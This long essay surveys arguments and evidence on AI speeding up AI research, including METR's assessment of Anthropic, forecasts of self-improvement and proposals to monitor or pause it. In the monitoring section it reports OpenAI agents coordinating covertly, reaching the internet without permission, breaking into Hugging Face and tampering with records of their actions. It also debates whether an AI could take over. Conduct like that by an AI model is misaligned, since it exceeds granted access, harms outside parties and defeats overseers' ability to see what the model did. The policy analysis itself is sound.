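Ord proves more generally that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks toward zero fast enough, no matter how large the gain in each generation. Since real training runs can't become arbitrarily short, he concludes that the vertical curves in many models of an explosion are less likely than they look.

This is only partly reassuring, because growth can still be faster than exponential with rounds of a fixed length if each round brings a bigger multiple than the last, such as twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold. Ord regards this as the default form of explosive growth. Most people would also call exponential growth an explosion if it meant doubling every three months.

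Developers can also shorten the wait by giving a finished model further training, or by changing the harness around it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does without any retraining. More efficient training lets them reach a given level sooner. GovAI says it is unclear how far these methods can go. Hardware improvements take much longer, because an advanced chip takes months to manufacture. The length of training runs therefore matters mainly for an explosion driven by software.

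### How near the threshold was

Most of these models describe a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would have to be true earlier, while people still do part of it. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up although compute and the number of human researchers stay the same. In their basic model this happens if

D + (A × B) > 1

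Here A is the percentage by which AI capability rises when software improves by 1%, and B is the percentage by which the output of new software improvements rises when AI gets 1% more capable. D is the direct effect of better software on finding further improvements, apart from any help from AI. D is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

Suppose D is 0.6, A is 0.5 and B is 0.7. The total is 0.95, and progress slows down unless people or compute are added. If AI becomes more useful in research and B rises to 0.9, the total is 1.05 and progress speeds up on its own. When the total is already close to 1, a modest improvement can therefore turn a slowdown into an acceleration. A shortage of chips or data would lower A or B, which could end an acceleration that had already begun.

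Cunningham and colleagues compare this with real figures using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability on a single scale. They find that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on what engineers at AI companies report about their own gains, and say it has been rising.

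By this estimate, the loop was not yet strong enough to speed up without outside help. The 9% is a rough estimate and may well be too high, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The 15% depends on a chain of other uncertain numbers. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a rapid, sustained acceleration.

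They also list data that AI companies could publish to reduce the uncertainty, such as how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. Later measurements give more direct evidence on the separate question of how much AI had sped up progress by then.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Of the skeptics in Hutson's article, only the AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes compounding itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, he writes that recursive self-improvement requires that the loop be closed, that each model bring bigger improvements than the last, and that the process keep running without losing efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

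Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can work on improving a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at something else. He remembers the excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but says AutoML never changed his job.

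He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four of them. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. If agents assign the tasks instead, they run into a similar problem, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

In August 2026, OpenAI's agents did about three days of work for each day of human labor, which is roughly the ratio Lambert thinks people can easily manage. But the ratio was still climbing steeply, so it doesn't yet show where the returns run out.

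The remaining friction Lambert describes is that people decide who gets the chips. He thinks this slows progress only slightly but should reassure anyone who fears losing control of AI, since no company is likely to leave billions of dollars of compute entirely to AI.

His best argument is about new paradigms. He writes that AI can automate engineering and much routine research, but he sees no similar path to discoveries that change the whole approach, such as models that keep learning after their release. If the current approach can improve only so far, faster work within it will reach that limit sooner. This is a claim that r will fall, and the historical estimates can't refute it, because they come from a period when people supplied the new paradigms.

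The forecast of linear progress is harder to assess, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. As with chess ratings, scores on a test of ability can rise linearly while efficiency grows exponentially. Although Lambert denies that progress will accelerate sharply, he expects large, socially destabilizing changes within a few years and thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers, in the loose sense of the phrase.

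### Ball on routine work and tacit knowledge

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that the gains might compound but doubts that the result would be all-powerful.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 are "grinding" away at small improvements to existing methods and 200 are looking for new paradigms. He expects AI to automate the routine work first, because much of it is software engineering. The 200 would also benefit, because a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test far more ideas, even if the juniors had none of their own. Both groups would still compete for compute, and Ball thinks the office politics of dividing it up would be much harder to automate than coding.

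His scenarios start from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human researchers make a lab's models about four times as efficient each year. If people have already found most of the practical gains, automation might raise this to 4.8 times, or perhaps eight. If many gains remain, ten times as many researchers might raise it to 40 times.

These figures differ less than they appear to. Efficiency that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. At eightfold it doubles every four months, and at 40-fold every 2.3 months, so even the most extreme of these scenarios speeds up progress less than threefold. Each scenario also involves only a single increase in the rate, while an explosion would require the rate to keep rising as the automated researchers improved.

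Ball considers that too in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published a week later. In his bearish case, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four, which is still a considerable acceleration. In his bullish case, an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence within a few months to two years of the start of serious automation. He calls both "live possibilities" but thinks something in between is most likely. He wants independent experts to check what the companies say about their safety practices.

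Ball explains his skepticism about the effects in another essay, *2023*, which he published in March 2026 to say why he is "not a doomer". He argues that intelligence is different from knowledge. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball but would do worse on a modern biology test. Much of the world's knowledge also isn't written down. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what the company knows. Other knowledge exists only in the way its employees work together, and no one employee has all of it. Ball takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could collect the knowledge scattered through an economy.

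Some knowledge doesn't exist yet. Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain, and asks exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years. He thinks no intelligence could work this out before the water has formed them. Scientists also have to run experiments and companies have to try things out, which takes time and money. He concludes that an AI system, however intelligent, would fail to take over the world, because too many of the steps require capital, hidden knowledge or the cooperation of systems that people oversee.

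The argument works well against the idea that a superintelligence could deduce everything from first principles. It is also a good reason to expect the hardware loop to be slow, since an AI that designed a perfect chip would still need TSMC, or years of learning, to make it. The argument is much weaker against a software explosion, because most of the knowledge needed to improve AI software is inside the AI companies, where the models already work, and many of the experiments run on computers.

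Ball's claim about a takeover is less certain. An AI system wouldn't have to know everything to beat its opponents in a conflict, and it could learn as people do, by asking, hiring and experimenting. GovAI, which takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, agrees with Ball that superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

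### The case for keeping people in the loop

Jeff Clune expects self-improving AI and is trying to build it, but in Hutson's article he admits that the pieces currently work "OK but not great". This leaves open whether better pieces would make the gains compound. According to GovAI's paper, which Clune also signed, they could.

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta object to the goal of building AI that improves itself alone. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they call for AI that does research with people, which they call co-improvement. They claim this would be both faster and safer. Foerster had helped create the first AI Scientist, and the paper now contrasts its aim of better research with using full automation to produce more papers.

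Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI would make faster progress together because they are good at different things. Big advances in AI have usually combined a new method with new data. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, made it possible to show how well the neural network AlexNet worked. People found such combinations after many failed attempts, and Weston and Foerster think a good AI collaborator would help people find the next ones sooner. AI became good at coding after developers deliberately worked on that skill, so the two researchers propose testing and training AI on research collaboration too, from choosing problems to analyzing errors.

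The safety argument is that people who take part in every step have more chances to notice problems. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out human needs. People working alongside the AI could correct the goal along the way and use the AI's help to find flaws in its design.

Weston and Foerster do not dispute that the gains compound. They expect AI to far surpass people at every measurable task in the long run, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself.

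This makes the claim about speed hard to sustain for long. The paper reports no experiment that compares the two approaches, although the claim is plausible for 2025 and 2026, when agents still needed frequent correction. But if AI keeps getting faster, the human part of a project will increasingly limit the speed of the whole, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose the AI's part takes an hour and the human part takes 24. If the AI could do the human part in another hour, removing the people would cut the project from 25 hours to two. A company in a race would then have a strong incentive to do without them, and safety would be the main reason left for keeping them.

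## How far AI had sped up AI research by November 2026

In Hutson's article, Jeff Clune forecasts that recursively self-improving systems are "right around the corner". Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research is one way to test this forecast before such systems appear. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough measurement so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason, but it could publish little of its evidence.

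### What Clune and Clark forecast

Clune has argued for this kind of AI for years. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he proposed an algorithm that would learn by itself how to produce general AI, so people wouldn't have to invent every piece and fit them together. He considers the current pieces only passable, so by "right around the corner" he seems to mean that they exist but need improvement.

Clune's odds are more cautious than the phrase. He gives a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five, so he thinks it unlikely that anyone will have such a system by mid-2028. He also has a financial reason to sound confident, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which launched days after the article appeared. But the 2019 paper shows that he was pursuing the idea long before the company launched.

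Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there is about a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its successor unaided by the end of 2028. Spreading Clune's odds evenly between his two dates gives only about 20% for the same deadline. Clark and Clune may have different systems in mind, since Clark's forecast explicitly rules out human help. A simple model that Kwa published in METR's notes in February 2026 is more conservative than Clark's forecast and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

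In a joint statement reproduced on Clark's website, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

The current pace of research offers evidence about these forecasts before their deadlines, which won't settle much themselves. If nobody has such a system at the end of 2028, a forecaster who said 60% could have been unlucky, and Clune's odds would still look reasonable.

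### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more access than outsiders usually get. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on these sources and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

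Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

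Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

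METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. It still criticized the redactions, writing that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

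### From benchmark scores to a speedup

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The index joins many benchmarks into one scale with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a standard version of the method,

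expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a value of s, which sets how sharply scores on it rise with ability. If s is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points above it should score 73%, and one 40 points above it 98%. At that level, a good model and a better one get almost the same score, and METR notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

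A computer looks for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so nobody has to test every model on every benchmark. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Because these benchmarks overlap little with the public ones, the index's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

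To look for an acceleration, researchers plot the scores against time, fit one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and calculate

speedup = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

METR's later line rises by about 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's main estimate of 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. By that estimate, Anthropic's progress between October 2025 and October 2026 would have taken nearly two years at the earlier rate.

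METR also included models that Anthropic had never released, dating them by when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The newer internal models make that argument harder to defend, and they raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

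The 95% interval for the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so the size of a step near the top depends partly on how much harder the hardest tasks are.

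When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. If the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, the later rise looks too steep, and 1.4 may be closer to the truth. If other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, the figure for Anthropic alone may be more accurate. The public data don't show which explanation is right.

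### What else could have made the line steeper

Even if the rate did double, the index can't show why. One possible cause is a single large improvement. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds another 10 points once. The index rises by 25 points that year, so progress appears to be 1.67 times as fast as before. If the index rises by the usual 15 points the next year, the average over both years is only 1.33 times the old rate. Later models can therefore show whether a one-time jump explains the whole increase, and METR's newer data made a lasting change look more likely.

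A jump may still explain some of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, and this version also fit the data well. The user suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, because two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mention it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favors a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

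Another cause may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of these models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that mainly OpenAI's models sped up. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their scores began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2025. The writer asks why this couldn't be the same speedup from reasoning models, happening later.

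This is a serious objection. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain the acceleration, so the index's slope can evidently double without much help from AI. A delayed effect at Anthropic would also fit METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But a single change of method should eventually produce a straight line at the new slope. If dprkay is right that the line became steeper again during 2026, reasoning models alone would not explain it well. There are still too few models, and their scores are too uncertain, to tell whether it did.

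METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the old rate is 1 and the new one 1.9, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. As a possible explanation, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But Anthropic's own staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI, and METR's strongest reasons for its guess may be in the redacted material.

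The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

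1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the unredacted report that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

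In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

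Whether the published figures meet the threshold depends on how strictly one reads the policy. A rate of 1.9 is just under two, and the interval around it extends well in both directions. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy covers overall capabilities. If AI alone had to account for the whole doubling, 1.7 wouldn't be enough. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and it counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, though a company that wanted to could still argue the opposite.

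### How much faster the researchers would be

Cotra draws a further conclusion. If AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute. AI assistance speeds up the work on algorithms, but compute keeps growing at its old rate. If c is the share of earlier progress that came from compute, then

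speedup of algorithmic progress = (overall speedup − c) / (1 − c)

Doubling the overall rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast if c is one half, and 2.5 times as fast if c is one third.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same compute takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. The square makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table uses c = ½.

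| Overall speedup | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's findings include all four overall speedups in the table, either as estimates or as results that wouldn't surprise METR. These speedups imply anything from AI helping a laboratory modestly to AI transforming how it works. Cotra's figure is about ten times, somewhat higher than the formula gives. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace.

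In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That matches Cotra's figure, but METR calls the polls very loose evidence, and programmers have overestimated AI's help before. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times, based on Anthropic's code output in the second quarter, fits an overall speedup of 1.3 times instead. His figure covers only coding and is several months older, so the two estimates could both be right if AI's help grew quickly over the summer. One of the models could also be wrong.

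### How much work AI does with little supervision

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the change over twelve months "nothing short of a paradigm shift".

The 26% alone isn't enough for a doubling. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the overall speedup would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, by Amdahl's law. For a doubling, AI would also have to make people considerably faster at the work they still supervise closely.

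Extending the trend gives very different dates depending on the assumed growth curve. If the share kept rising by 5 percentage points a month, it would reach 100% around November 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of automated to remaining work grows by a constant factor each month. That ratio rose about 35-fold in five months, and another 35-fold rise would take the share to 92% by January 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data more cautiously. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

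All these extrapolations assume that the remaining work is much like the work already automated. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding about bottlenecks was one of the more important ones for Clune's forecast, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind it.

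### Evidence from outside Anthropic

On 20 November METR followed its assessment with an update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Such measurements become difficult partly because they rely on comparisons with people. To find out whether a model can do a month's work, researchers need tasks of that length and a good estimate of how long a skilled person would take. Hiring people to do many such tasks is slow and expensive, and there may be a better model by the time they finish.

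Public models also only partly show what is happening inside the companies, which use their newest models before releasing them. But outsiders can repeat the tests on public models, which they can't do with Anthropic's redacted data.

Salvaggio's objection that recent gains are mostly on tasks a program can check applies directly to the AECI, because a benchmark index largely measures such tasks. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration of 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify, and METR says the link between its figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain. These caveats are a strong reason not to apply "twice as fast" to everything AI can do. They count less against the claim that AI speeds up AI research, because much of that research is code and experiments that programs can check.

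If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should also be arriving faster. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this in an August 2026 note, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. One advantage of these records is that developers don't usually tune models to improve them. But a simple count can give a trivial result the same weight as a major one, and more discoveries may only mean that more people are looking. The note was also too early to cover the last part of METR's period at Anthropic.

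Revenue is another measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of the frontier companies, excluding Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company having to speed up. A capabilities index can accelerate in the same way if a faster-improving company takes the lead.

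### What would count as the forecast coming true

Clune's forecast had arguably come true by November 2026 under the broad definition of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's models helped build better models, which were then more useful for building the next ones, and METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration. People still directed the work, which that definition allows. Clune surely meant more, since he spoke of such systems as still to come.

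*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a stricter, numerical test. AI research would be fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25%. A company that was already improving its models twice as fast as before would therefore have to keep improving them at more than 1.5 times the old rate without those staff. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary. She also describes a much earlier milestone, "adequacy", which AI reaches when it can make any progress without people.

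Clark's forecast falls between these two. An AI that builds a better successor unaided has passed adequacy, but it might take five years to do what a staffed laboratory does in six months. The forecast would then be correct, but the AI would make little practical difference. No company will stop using human researchers just to test this, but it could give AI agents a fixed amount of compute, have them develop a small model from start to finish, and compare the result with that of a human team using the same tools. If the agents' model were nearly as good, that would be much better evidence than the share of code they write.

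Even full automation of AI research wouldn't show that each advance speeds up the next. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Each step would have to take less time than the last, as in Solomonoff's model. The time needed for training runs would eventually keep the steps from getting shorter, though perhaps only after a great deal of progress.

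The index should keep rising at about 29 points a year if the acceleration doesn't compound, but if it does, the index should rise faster with each new generation of models, even after allowing for growth in staff and compute. METR's assessment covers one such change in the rate, so at least one more is needed to tell which is happening.

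## Proposals to watch, limit or pause self-improving AI

Governments and AI companies may have to decide how to respond to the acceleration before anyone knows whether it compounds. In Hutson's article, David Krueger calls for a global pause and suggests AI writing 99% of code as one possible trigger. Dean Ball rejects the catastrophe scenario but wants close monitoring of the companies doing this research.

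### Krueger's 99%

Companies already track how much of their code AI writes, but whether that share has reached 99% depends on which code counts. Anthropic puts Claude's share at over 80%, or at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines, 800 of them Claude's, and Claude also writes 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts. Claude's share is 80% without the scripts and 90% with them. If Claude had written 19,000 lines of scripts instead, its share including them would be 99%, though people would still have written the same 200 lines.

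The count can also be too low, because older automatic tools write some of the code. If they wrote 2% of a company's code, AI's share could never pass 98%, even if people wrote none of it.

AI's share can also rise without people writing any less. The code-hosting site GitHub received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on pace for 14 billion a year. If people had made all the 2025 commits and kept making a billion a year, AI's share would already be 93%.

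Above all, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to who directs the work. The Anthropic employee who had written no code for five months had individually passed Krueger's threshold, but still had a job directing Claude. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, far below its share of the code. AI could write 99% of a company's code for years while people chose the goals and decided which results to trust.

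The best defense of the trigger is that an alarm only has to be simple and go off in time. Some of the researchers Field interviewed defended crude red lines similarly. But a false alarm would be very expensive if it stopped AI development worldwide, and a company that wanted to avoid a pause could easily keep its share at 98%. The share of research that AI does with little supervision would be a better trigger because it is closer to what worries Krueger, but it is harder to measure, and for now Anthropic produces its own figure.

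### Monitoring the companies

Monitoring can start before people agree on when self-improving AI becomes dangerous. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in February 2026 that he expected the automation of AI research to expand considerably within a year, and he wanted independent experts to check AI companies' safety claims.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

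This arrangement is flawed because a company can limit what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic did this with METR's October assessment to avoid helping competitors. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is much better than having no right to mention them.

GovAI therefore suggests that governments consider making companies report to them and to outside auditors. An inspector can examine a trade secret without publishing it, which largely answers Anthropic's reason for the redactions. GovAI's list of what to report includes:

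- how a company divides research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, which would improve estimates of r;
- what fraction of research contributions AI makes, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, which could show that an explosion had begun;
- how the company decides to use a new model more widely in its own research, who oversees that use, and what has gone wrong.

GovAI says existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. It also suggests stationing outsiders inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

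An incident during OpenAI's internal use of AI agents shows why a rule that applies only when a company releases a model to customers can come too late. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to GovAI, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

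Reporting takes companies time, and leaks of the reported information could help competitors. GovAI would apply the strictest requirements only to companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some set level. That keeps the burden off small firms, though someone still has to choose the level. Monitoring would not slow AI development by itself, so it would satisfy Ball but not Krueger.

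### A slowdown that competitors can check

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, so that safety research and society can catch up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It lists what this would take:

- Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
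- Each of them can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

The second condition is the hardest. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the chips have many other uses, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. It responds that countries have built verification systems before, for example under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But it admits that such systems took decades to build and that there isn't that much time now. It hasn't said who would do the checking.

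Inspectors could look for the largest training runs, which need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But they would have to know how large a dangerous run is, and outsiders have judged this badly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

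The number of chips a training run needs also keeps falling. If software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, as GovAI estimates they now do, a run that needs 60,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 after a year. A pause that stopped large training runs but let research continue would become harder to verify every month, and would allow a big jump in capabilities when it ended. To avoid this, the agreement would have to cover research too, which is even easier to hide.

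A company can pause alone without any of these mechanisms. Anthropic argued in mid-2026 that pausing alone would mostly just change who was in the lead. According to Faisal, it nevertheless delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about self-improvement. At the rate METR measured, six weeks of progress equals about three points on Anthropic's capability index, so the delay matters little unless other companies join in.

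Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a more limited measure, under which a laboratory that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. A laboratory that finished a new model every 60 days, but had to wait another 30 before using it to help build the next, would complete about four generations a year instead of six. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model would keep working during the wait. Inspectors inside the company would have to check which models its research agents were running on, which seems much easier than proving that nobody anywhere is training a model.

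### Constraining an explosion and preparing for one

GovAI wants governments to have ways to constrain an explosion in place before one starts, because normal lawmaking would be too slow afterwards. It doesn't call for an immediate pause. Governments could require companies to have adequate safety measures before continuing development, and could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also develop ways to pause particular AI research jobs in a data center, and require companies to run some research agents on networks with no outside connection.

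Such limits would require regulators to measure capability and to tell research jobs from ordinary ones. The most serious objection is that a government could abuse these powers. GovAI gives the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favors. It replies only that policymakers should weigh this danger and the harm from delayed progress against the danger of an unchecked intelligence explosion. Setting the same thresholds for all companies in advance would leave officials less room for favoritism but make bad thresholds harder to correct.

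Preparing for an intelligence explosion depends less on measurement. GovAI recommends emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control, along with safeguards against illegal government use of AI. It also recommends better medical defenses, because AI may speed up threats more than protection. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. If no explosion comes, some of this money will have been spent on a threat that never arrived, though better defenses against epidemics would still be useful.

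### OpenAI's speed limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of Chan's co-authors on the GovAI paper. Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for a limit.

Before each new word or word fragment, called a token, the model gives every possible token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

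loss = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text continues with "drank milk", and the model gave "drank" a probability of 1/8 and "milk" 1/2. The loss is (2.08 + 0.69) / 2 = 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from better prediction. Understanding the mathematics, for example, helps a model predict the next line of a proof. Measuring prediction also works the same way whether people or AI systems made the improvement, which makes it convenient for tracking self-improvement.

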